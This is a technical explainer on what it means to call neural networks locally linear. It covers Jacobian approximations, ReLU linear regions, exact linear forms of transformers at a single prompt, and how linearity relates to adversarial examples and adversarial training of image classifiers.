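# Local linearity in neural networks: when a linear approximation of a model's internals can control or explain it

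## What it means to call a network locally linear

A neural network is a function built from many simple steps. Some are linear, meaning they multiply a vector by a matrix, and some are affine, meaning they also add a constant vector. A stack of linear steps is equivalent to a single matrix, which can do very little, so designers put nonlinear steps in between. This makes the whole function hard to reason about. Many methods for explaining networks, or for changing their behaviour from the inside, therefore replace part of the network with a linear map that matches it near its current state. People often justify this by calling the network "locally linear", but that phrase covers several different claims, which need different evidence and support different uses.

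### The parts of a transformer, and two ways to disturb them

A network computes in layers, and the vector of numbers it computes at some layer for a given input is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write this as

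xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

where xᵢ is the stream entering layer i and cᵢ is that layer's contribution. Two blocks produce the contribution. The attention block moves information between token positions by taking a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, with weights that themselves depend on the activations. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: a matrix, then a nonlinear function applied to each number, then another matrix. A normalization step usually comes before each block and divides the vector by a measure of its own size. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. The nonlinearity comes from the attention weights, the function inside the MLP and the division in the normalization.

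A perturbation is a change added to an activation. Activation patching is one of two common kinds. An experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces one activation with its value from a run on another input, and continues the computation. The resulting change in the output measures how much that activation contributes to the difference between the two runs.

A steering vector is a fixed direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its text less toxic. A common way to compute one is to average the activations over prompts that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that show the opposite. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) also uses this method.

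An experimenter can shorten a steering vector to make a smaller change, but the size of the change made by a patch is fixed by the two inputs and may be large.

### The Jacobian and the error it leaves

Let f be any part of the network that takes an activation a to a single number, such as the difference between the logits of two candidate words. Add a perturbation d. If f is smooth, its Taylor expansion is

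f(a + d) = f(a) + J d + ½ dᵀH d + r(d)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives at a. It has one row for each output, and each entry is the rate at which one output number changes with one input number. If there is only one output, that row is the gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and dᵀH d measures the curvature along d, or how fast the derivative changes in that direction. The last term contains everything of third order and above. The first-order approximation keeps only f(a) + J d.

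Patrawala and colleagues interpret a layer's Jacobian, J, as a description of what the layer does to a small change in its input. If the previous layer's output changes by a small enough d, the next layer's contribution changes by about J d. If d is an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, then J d = λd, and the residual stream carries about (1 + λ)d onward. The layer therefore cancels the change when λ = −1 and amplifies it by half when λ = 0.5.

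Halving the perturbation d cuts the quadratic term to a quarter, so the error of the first-order approximation shrinks faster than the perturbation does. This holds for every smooth function, including a sine wave and a transformer with random weights. Almost any function is therefore locally linear in the limit of vanishing perturbations. To be informative about a particular network, a claim of local linearity has to specify how far the approximation reaches and how good it is over that distance.

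A short calculation shows what decides the answer. Skifstad and colleagues assume, for each layer, a constant L such that the whole error of the approximation is at most ½L‖d‖². Move a distance s along a unit direction u. The predicted change has size s‖Ju‖, so the error relative to it is at most Ls / (2‖Ju‖), and it stays below a tolerance ε as long as

s ≤ 2ε‖Ju‖ / L

The linearity radius along u is the largest perturbation for which the approximation stays within the stated error, and this formula gives a lower bound on it. The bound rises with sensitivity, falls with curvature, and drops to zero where Ju does. So the gradient offers the least assurance about larger perturbations in directions where the network looks locally inert. This is a problem because people want to use gradients to conclude that a direction does not matter.

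### What a claim has to fix

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes a local explanation of a prediction as a simple model fitted to a complicated one over a chosen neighbourhood, using a chosen measure of loss. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists eight methods that do this with a linear model, including plain gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. Two linear approximations of the same network at the same input can disagree without either being wrong if they cover different neighbourhoods.

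Calling a network's internals locally linear requires specifying the map, the point, the directions, the distance and the error measure.

The map may be one layer or the whole remainder of the network. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of their Jacobians. But later layers transform the approximation errors from earlier layers and add their own, so good accuracy at each layer does not guarantee good accuracy from end to end. It also matters whether the map includes the residual connection, which carries the layer's input past it unchanged. If a layer's own response to a push is a tenth the size of the push, then guessing that the push passes through unchanged is off by only about 10%, even though the guess uses no knowledge of the layer.

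A local linear approximation uses the derivative at one point, meaning a particular activation and the input that produced it. Results for one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

The choice of directions matters because a test along single axes can miss curvature. For example, in f(x, y) = x + y + xy, changing x alone or y alone from the origin changes the output linearly. But increasing both by 1 raises the output by 3, while the linear approximation predicts 2. Tests along random directions may likewise give different results from tests along directions that carry meaning for the model.

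The size of a perturbation is meaningful only relative to the size of the activations. Patrawala and colleagues measure it in multiples of the previous layer's contribution. In the model families where they find that adjacent layers oppose one another, the next layer's opposition grows roughly linearly as they scale that contribution up to double its size. Beyond that, the capacity to correct begins to weaken. A Jacobian computed at the unperturbed state doesn't show where this weakening begins.

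Whether a linear approximation counts as accurate depends on the error measure. Cosine similarity between the predicted and actual change ignores the size of the change, and relative error can be very large just because the true effect is close to zero.

In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) come close to a fully specified claim of local linearity for GPT-2-style models. Their main prompt is a list of country-capital facts that ends with "The capital of Spain is", and their usual output is the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London". In one test, they push the residual stream after layer 7, at the last token, along two directions and along their sum, over a range of amplitudes. They measure the gap between the actual response and a straight line through the origin, divided by the height of the line. They also test superposition, which means that the response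 to both pushes together equals the sum of the responses to each push alone. Both errors stay mostly below 0.2 over the range shown.

This is evidence of a bounded linear regime, but only at one site and by a fairly loose standard (0.2 is a reference level they chose for reading the plot). The straight line is also fitted to measured responses near zero. When Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez instead use the gradient to predict responses at many sites, the pooled predictions track the measurements, but their single-site examples range from close agreement to strong nonlinearity. The radius of the linear regime evidently depends on the site perturbed.

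### Four claims that share the name

The first claim is that f is exactly linear in a region, meaning that f(a) = Wa + b for every a in that region, with one fixed W and b. Networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have this property. Within the region, W predicts the effect of any perturbation without error, explains every input in the same way, and can guide an intervention up to the boundary. This is of little use if the region is tiny, and exact linearity doesn't guarantee any minimum size. Standard transformers generally have no such regions because they use softmax attention and normalization.

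The second claim concerns a single input. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) fixes the gates, attention weights and normalization factors at the values they take on one prompt. The resulting map is linear in the input, and for several open models it reproduces the predicted output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million. Despite the title, Golden states that this linear map holds only at that input and fails at nearby ones.

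The Swish function, common in language models, is x · σ(x), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. At x = 2, the factor σ(x) is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the factor at that value gives a linear function that matches Swish exactly at x = 2. At x = 3, the frozen form gives 2.642, while the true output is 2.858. The first-order approximation, which uses the true derivative at 2, gives 2.852.

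Exactness at one point is also easy to achieve. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y, but it contains no information about the network beyond that pair. A frozen form contains more because it uses the model's own weights and, given the gates, can divide an output among the input tokens. This is a kind of explanation, but it doesn't support prediction or intervention, because changing the input would also change the gates.

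*TensorLens* (2026) linearizes an entire transformer at a given input and bounds the error of this approximation on perturbed inputs. The bound is the size of the linear map times the size of the perturbation, plus the size of the true change in output. By the triangle inequality, the same bound holds for any linear map that is exact at the original input. Predicting no change in output would give an error equal to the second term alone, so the bound gives no reason to prefer the linearization over that prediction.

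The third claim is that the linear approximation is accurate within a radius, which the calculation with L and ε describes. Gradients need this accuracy to predict the effects of small interventions or to rank many of them with little compute, as attribution patching does when it estimates the effects of patches without running them. The claim supports interventions only up to that radius. It explains only a limited amount, because the Jacobian shows which small changes would have mattered at that point, not how the network arrived at its output.

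The fourth claim is that a single matrix works for many inputs. Skifstad and colleagues use "local linearity" in this sense, to mean that within one layer, the Jacobians at different activations the model actually reaches are similar. If so, an engineer can compute the matrix once and reuse it on new prompts, for prediction or automatic control. The matrix might also describe what the layer does in general.

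Having the same Jacobian at different inputs does not imply that a linear approximation is accurate within a given radius of each input, nor does the reverse hold. The function x² has a very accurate linear approximation near x = 10 (a step of 0.1 raises it by 2.01, where the slope predicts 2), but its slope at −10 has the opposite sign. The function x + sin x has slope 2 at 0, 2π and 4π, so anyone who sampled only those inputs would find the same Jacobian at each one. Yet a step of π from 0 raises the output by π, half of what the slope predicts.

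The change in f between two activations equals the average Jacobian along the line segment between them, multiplied by the displacement. The Jacobian can be the same at both endpoints and still vary in between, so f is affine on the segment only if the Jacobian is constant along all of it.

### Directions for concepts, and linearity in the weights

The linear representation hypothesis is often mentioned alongside these four ideas, but it is a separate claim about what activations contain. In its popular form, the claim is that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this form to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis as h = c₁ + … + cₙ, where h is an activation and each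 c is the vector for one concept. Local linearity concerns how the rest of the network responds when activations change.

Some formulations make the distinction less clear. Lee and colleagues describe one by Park and colleagues, which includes the condition that adding a steering vector modifies the concept. That condition doesn't require the change to be proportional to the vector added.

A toy network shows that a concept can be a direction in activation space even when a linear approximation of the next layer fails for a large push along that direction. Suppose a concept, such as how positive a film review is, has strength s, and the activation is sv plus components at right angles to v, where v is a unit vector. A linear readout along v recovers s exactly, so the concept is a direction. Suppose also that the next layer outputs σ(20(s − 0.5)). At s = 0 the slope of this output is about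 0.0009, so the first-order approximation predicts that a push of 1 along v will raise the output by about 0.0009. The output actually rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Almost all of the rise happens around s = 0.5, and pushing further adds almost nothing.

Trained models can respond in much this shape. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation of the small model Qwen2-0.5B in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. When the prompts had different meanings, the output barely changed near either end and changed sharply in between. They did not show that these lines were concept directions, so the experiment is evidence about the model's response but does not test the hypothesis about representation. Conversely, a nonlinear representation does not rule out a nearly linear response.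 Lee and colleagues report work in which days of the week lie on a circle in a language model's activations, and a smooth network could still respond almost linearly to small steps around that circle.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a concept represented as a displacement from one represented as the weights of a linear readout. Both are lists of d numbers, but they are different objects. If one coordinate of the activation is multiplied by ten, the displacement's entry is also multiplied by ten, while the readout's entry must be divided by ten to give the same reading. This matters when comparing a gradient with a steering vector, because a gradient behaves like a readout and a steering vector like a displacement. Their dot product, which is the first-order prediction, does not depend on the scaling, but the angle between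 them does.

The other related property is linearity in the weights. A network's output depends on its input and its weights, and training changes the weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced a matrix built from the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers this matrix stays constant throughout training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) showed that such a network therefore trains like a model that is linear in its weights.

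Every claim in the previous section is about varying the activations while the weights stay fixed, so this result is not evidence for or against them. For example, the formula w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² is linear in its three weights, which makes it easy to fit to data, but for any fixed weights with w₂ ≠ 0 it is a parabola in x.

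## Exact linearity inside regions, and what image classifiers showed

Exact linearity inside a region is the strongest of the four claims, and for a ReLU network it follows from the network's arithmetic alone. Experiments are needed to find out how large the regions are and whether a network stays close to linear over distances that matter in practice. Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers because the standard attacks on them rely on gradients.

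### Why a ReLU network is affine in pieces

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. Call this number z. Applying ReLU is the same as multiplying z by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it is not. For a network with one hidden layer, put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D(x). The network is then

f(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁ x + c

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and c gathers the bias terms. Both D(x) and c change only when some neuron switches on or off. Wherever the on/off pattern stays the same, they are constant and f is affine, with the matrix W₂DW₁.

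Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

At the input (1, 0.5) both neurons are on with the value 0.5, so y = −0.5. As long as both stay on, y = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, and the gradient is (−1, 3). At (1, 0.9) the linear prediction is −0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is correct. At (1, 1.5) the prediction is 2.5 but the true value is 1.5, because the second neuron switches off at x₂ = 1 and beyond that point y rises with x₂ at a rate of 1 instead of 3.

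The gradient of y at (1, 0.5) does not show where this switch lies, but the hidden neurons' values and gradients do. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a neuron's switching surface lies at a distance |z| / ‖∇z‖ from the input, where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the input. The smallest such distance over all neurons is the radius of the largest ball around the input within which the on/off pattern cannot change. In the example, this distance is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, for both neurons.

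The argument extends to deeper networks one layer at a time. Inside a region of the first layer, each second-layer neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so its switching surface is flat there, though it can bend where it crosses into the next region. A complete on/off pattern therefore gives one linear inequality per neuron, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex polyhedron.

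The set of inputs that share an on/off pattern is convex, which gives a test for linearity that takes little compute. If two inputs have the same pattern, so does every point on the line between them, and the network is affine along that whole line. Equal Jacobians at the two inputs would not guarantee this. The test also works for activations, because the layers after any given point form a ReLU network of their own.

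### How many regions there are

A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, and therefore at most 2ᴺ linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, because each layer can map several parts of its input space onto the same set of outputs, so that later layers repeat their computation on each part. For example, the function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Twenty copies use 40 neurons and give more than a million linear pieces.

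Very few settings of the weights produce nearly that many regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network of this kind, which removed most of the pieces. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the weights preserves every region, so the probability of getting a network with many regions is not zero, though they acknowledged that it might be very small.

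Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a randomly initialized network, the average number of regions along a line through input space is proportional to the number of neurons. A neuron creates boundaries on the line where its z crosses zero, which happens only a few times when gradients are of moderate size. They then trained networks on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of neurons and stayed near its initial value throughout training, falling slightly early on and then recovering.

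Their second paper of that year, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extends the count to more dimensions. In a plane, a network with N neurons has about N²/2 regions, whatever its depth. For 96 neurons this gives 4,608, against a ceiling of 2⁹⁶. Hanin and Rolnick tried to raise the number by training such a network to memorize random labels, but it grew only by a small factor. (They count on/off patterns. Two neighbouring patterns can produce the same linear map, for instance when a whole layer is off, but this is rare enough that the two counts are usually close.)

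However, their theorem guarantees few regions only in low dimensions, such as on a line or plane. The bound grows as N to the power of the input dimension, divided by the factorial of that dimension, and when a network has no more neurons than inputs, the bound is 2ᴺ. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a network with 96 neurons falls into this case, and the theorem doesn't rule out every image having its own region.

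### How large they are, and what that guarantees

In the network that Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained on MNIST, each of the 10,000 test images fell into a different region. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary and found that it stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of neurons. With 192 neurons, this is about 0.002 to 0.008.

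Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger regions. Their method penalizes each hidden neuron for a long gradient and for a z close to zero, because either one brings a boundary closer. The radius here is that of the largest ball around a test image that stays inside the image's region.

| Training | Test accuracy | Regions among 10,000 test images | Median radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
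| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| Penalized, same accuracy | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.1070 |
| Penalized, slightly less accurate | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, one grey level is about 0.004, so changing a single pixel by one grey level moves the image more than six times the median radius in the ordinary network. A common attack on MNIST changes each pixel by 0.25, which moves the image a distance of 7. This is over 200 times the median radius even in the network with the largest regions.

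Almost no perturbation of interest, then, stays inside such a region. How well the linear approximation holds outside it depends on how much the slope changes at each boundary, which can't be inferred from the region's size. Suppose a network adds up 1,000 hinges spaced evenly between 0 and 1, each of which raises the slope by 0.001, so that its regions are 0.001 wide. A step from 0.5 to 0.6 crosses about 100 boundaries, yet the linear prediction of a 0.05 rise is reasonably close to the true rise of 0.055. In the two-neuron example, by contrast, a single boundary cut the slope from 3 to 1. A tiny region can therefore have a large or small linearity radius, and the only way to find out which is to measure at the relevant distance.

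Lee and colleagues made a similar measurement on a larger network, an 18-layer ResNet that classifies photographs into 256 categories. Finding exact radii required too much computation with about 270,000 input values, so they allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/256 and searched for the change that altered the gradient most. Training with their penalty lowered the median of this worst-case distortion by only about 6%, although the largest distortion fell by 29%. The search changed the prediction for only 42 of 1,024 images in the ordinary network and 40 in the penalized one. A gradient-based explanation can therefore change a lot while the classification it is supposed to explain stays the same.

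*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the data dropped significantly in the last phase of training, while the network became more robust to attack. Hanin and Rolnick measured regions over 20 passes through the data, so the two findings may describe different stages of training.

### Smooth activations have no linear regions

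Most current language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its second derivative is φ(x)(2 − x²), where φ is the standard normal density. This is zero only at x = ±√2, so GELU isn't linear on any interval. SwiGLU applies Swish to one linear map of the input and multiplies the result by a second linear map, so it would be curved even if Swish were linear.

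A trained transformer built from functions such as GELU, Swish, softmax and the usual normalization has no linear regions. These functions are analytic, meaning that near each point they equal their Taylor series, and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic. If an analytic function is affine on any patch, however small, it is affine everywhere, and a trained transformer isn't affine everywhere.

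Far from zero, GELU is nearly linear. At x = 3, it differs from x by about 0.004. A smooth network can therefore be nearly linear within some radius of a point without being exactly linear there. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in a language model are also a different phenomenon from linear regions, and are much larger.

### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Some researchers had suspected extreme nonlinearity instead.

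Their argument starts with a single linear unit, w·x, and an attacker who may change each input value by at most ε. The best attack moves every value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the output changes by εmn. If ε = 0.007 (about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in the version of ImageNet that Goodfellow and colleagues used) and m = 0.01, the output changes by 0.05 with 784 inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so its output changes by 10.5, although each value still moves by only 0.007. If all the weights are equally large and the signs of the changes are random, the photograph's output typically changes by only 0.03, because most of the effects cancel.

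For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The attack adds

d = ε sign(∇ℓ(x))

to the input. They named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses the first-order approximation at a single point to choose a perturbation of full size. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, which is deep and piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

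They also looked for linearity more directly by moving one MNIST image along the attack direction. The logits of a maxout network traced lines made of a few straight pieces, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. On altered images that fooled both the maxout network and a linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A model built from localized bumps instead of linear units agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. By 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted".

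The attack's success is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and it succeeds whenever the loss rises enough to change the answer. The first-order approximation could be wrong about the size of that rise by a factor of ten and the attack would still work. The logit plot is better evidence because it shows the response at every distance, but it covers only one image.

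Later measurements are evidence against the explanation, at least in its strict form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the region boundaries along lines through input space. An image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions, and the attack direction crossed significantly more boundaries than a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The measurements rule out a single affine function over the whole attack, but the number of boundaries alone doesn't show how far the response departs from a straight line, as the example with 1,000 hinges illustrates.

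*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) draws on earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that training on adversarial examples reduces the curvature of the loss, which is therefore higher in undefended networks. The curvature was also highest along the gradient, close to the direction an attacker takes.

This result concerns the loss, while the plot by Goodfellow and colleagues shows the logits, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The loss can be extremely curved even when the logits are exactly linear. For example, if a classifier has two classes and the logit of the right one leads by 10, the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.00005. If an attack then reduces the lead linearly to −10, the loss rises to about 10, but extrapolating from its slope at the starting point gives a rise of only 0.0009.

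The effect of dimension is the part of the linear explanation that holds up best. Many small input changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change, and a gradient computed at one point is often accurate enough to choose them. This doesn't require the network to be linear over the whole attack radius.

### Training for local linearity

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs. At every training step, an inner loop searches for the perturbation within the allowed radius that raises the loss most. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several gradient steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Each extra step requires another backward pass, which gives practitioners a strong incentive to use few steps.

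Qin and colleagues measured what this saving does to the loss. Their measure is the worst error of the first-order approximation within the attack radius:

γ = max |ℓ(x + d) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·d|, over all allowed d

In wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 per pixel, γ was on the order of 10 after training with one or two PGD steps, and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. Networks trained with one or two steps often resist weak attacks but fail against strong ones. Their loss surface is so convoluted that the gradient no longer leads to the harmful perturbations, even though these still exist.

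Qin and colleagues therefore penalized γ directly. Their starting point is the inequality

|ℓ(x + d) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |∇ℓ(x)·d| + γ

which says that an attack can raise the loss only if the gradient is steep or the linear approximation is poor. The training objective penalizes both terms. Linearity by itself is no protection: Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, whose logit is exactly linear, to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

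For the loss, however, a small γ does limit the steepness, because a loss can't be negative. If the loss is already near zero at x and the gradient is steep, the linear approximation gives a negative loss for a step against the gradient, which must be wrong. In symbols, |∇ℓ(x)·d| is at most ℓ(x) + γ. Qin and colleagues likewise found that penalizing γ alone can be enough, although including the gradient term worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

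On CIFAR-10, their larger network kept 56.44% accuracy under a weak attack and 52.81% under the strongest one they tried. With ordinary adversarial training, the same network did slightly better against the weak attack (57.94%) but worse against the strong one (49.79%), as expected if part of its apparent robustness came from a misleading gradient. On ImageNet, with a radius of 4/255, they reached 47% and trained five times faster than with adversarial training, because the search for the worst violation of linearity needs far fewer steps.

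### How single-step training collapses

The form of adversarial training that needs the least compute uses FGSM, a single gradient step, to produce the attacked inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way, its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But testing with the same one-step attack can be badly misleading. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly.

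The cause is that FGSM applies the first-order approximation all the way to the edge of the allowed radius, and training then lowers the loss at the point where the step lands. Training can do this by flattening the loss over the whole neighbourhood, which makes the network robust, or by bending the loss so that it is low at the landing point but higher on the way there. For example, let s be the distance along the attack direction, scaled so that the full radius is 1, and suppose the loss rises by 4s(1 − s). The slope at the start is 4, which predicts a rise of 4 at the edge, but the true rise there is zero, so training on that point has no rise to remove. An attack that takes smaller steps can stop halfway, where the loss has risen by 1.

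*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, links the collapse to this loss of local linearity. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes any difference in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. With this penalty, FGSM training no longer collapsed, even at larger attack radii, and the networks were as accurate on unaltered images as networks trained with ten PGD steps. The penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training and removed much of FGSM's speed advantage.

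The first signs of the collapse appear on a few training images, while the network as a whole still seems unaffected. The first-order approximation always predicts that an FGSM step will raise the loss, but *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that the step lowered it on these images. A penalty aimed at such cases prevented the collapse with negligible overhead.

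Researchers have since found several other remedies that require little extra computation. *SORA* lists random starting points, stronger noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and penalties that encourage local linearity. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead changes the shape of the attack step. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network kept 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and training it took 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training. The best single-step method in the comparison reached 50.10%.

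The same paper includes a control that restores the ordinary FGSM step and keeps the rest of the recipe, including the random starting point. Two of its three training runs ended at about 49% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the third, which differed only in its random seed, collapsed.

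## An exact linear form at a single input

A transformer built from smooth functions has no linear regions, but for any single prompt there is a linear map that gives exactly the model's output. The idea comes from ReLU networks. If such a network has no bias terms, the constant c in f(x) = W₂D(x)W₁x + c is zero, so the Jacobian times the input equals the output. Mohan and colleagues used this in 2019 to study networks that remove noise from images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues applied it in 2023 to the denoisers in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. They found that the Jacobian at each image acts as a filter adapted to that image and passes only a small number of recognizable patterns.

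*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies the method to transformers. The paper first appeared as *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, and the published version now describes the model as "pointwise" linear.

### Holding the gates, weights and scales fixed

Golden writes each of a transformer's three nonlinear operations as A(x)·x, the product of a factor that depends on the input and a part that is linear in the input.

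The simplest example is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For x = (3, 4), the divisor is 3.54, so the output is (0.85, 1.13). If the divisor is held fixed at 3.54, RMSNorm just multiplies its input by 1/3.54, which is linear.

The MLP block often uses SwiGLU, which computes Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx, where ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of Swish(Wx) are gate values that scale the entries of Zx, so SwiGLU equals G(x)Zx, where G(x) is the diagonal matrix of gate values. G(x) has the same role as the on/off matrix D(x) of a ReLU network, but its entries aren't limited to 0 and 1.

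In attention, the output at position i is a weighted average

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where W_V is a weight matrix and the weights aᵢⱼ come from a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Once these weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the vectors xⱼ.

The rest of the model consists of matrices and residual connections, which are already linear as long as the matrices come without bias terms. This is the case in many open models. Composing all the steps gives

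y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i (the vector that the model looks up for that token) and y is the output vector that the final matrix turns into logits. Each token has its own matrix Jᵢ⁺, which depends on the whole prompt. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, because the usual way to compute them is to run automatic differentiation with the gates, attention weights and divisors detached, meaning that the software treats them as constants. Detaching changes only the derivative and leaves the model's output as it was. The result is the frozen linear form of the whole model.

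### What the map looks like in language models

Golden computed the map for models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and for several others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. In double precision, the relative error of the reconstructed output was on the order of 10⁻¹⁴, and individual entries agreed to within 10⁻¹³. The error of one part in a million in the first version was for single precision, and the error in half precision was about 10⁻³. The error shrinks as precision increases, which suggests that it all comes from rounding. This confirms that the algebra and the code are correct. A transformer with random weights would pass the same test, so the result isn't specific to trained models.

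As a control, Golden multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the input, and the result was far from the output. The ordinary Jacobian could still be a good guide to small changes, because this control tests a very large one. If the output for a zero input is zero, then Jx equals f(x) only when the first-order approximation at x still holds at the zero vector.

Golden uses the singular value decomposition to see what a map does. The decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. Each term takes the input's component along the direction v, multiplies it by the strength σ, and adds the result along the direction u in the output. The stable rank, which is the sum of all the σ² divided by the largest σ², summarizes how many terms matter. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 for Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 for Llama 3.2 3B. For Qwen, this means the σ² of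 all the other terms add up to about 1% of the largest one on average. The matrices of later tokens had higher stable ranks in Qwen than in Llama.

Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces, but the measurement supports this only for one token's map on one prompt. Different prompts have different maps, and their leading directions could together span a large space. A low rank is also compatible with almost any behaviour at a single input, since the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps the input x to whatever output y the model produces.

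The directions are more informative. Golden translates output directions into words with the model's final matrix, and input directions by finding the token embeddings closest to them in direction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its leading output directions correspond to "most" and "first", and its input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with other tokens with no clear relation to the prompt.

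The same analysis works for the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the words from early layers are unintelligible. By about layer 25, they include "bridge", "highway" and "exit". The word this model predicts, "only", becomes prominent in later layers. The lists also contain "Saddam", "Elvis" and "metaphor". Golden interprets the lists by reading them, without a baseline for how many fitting words they would contain by chance.

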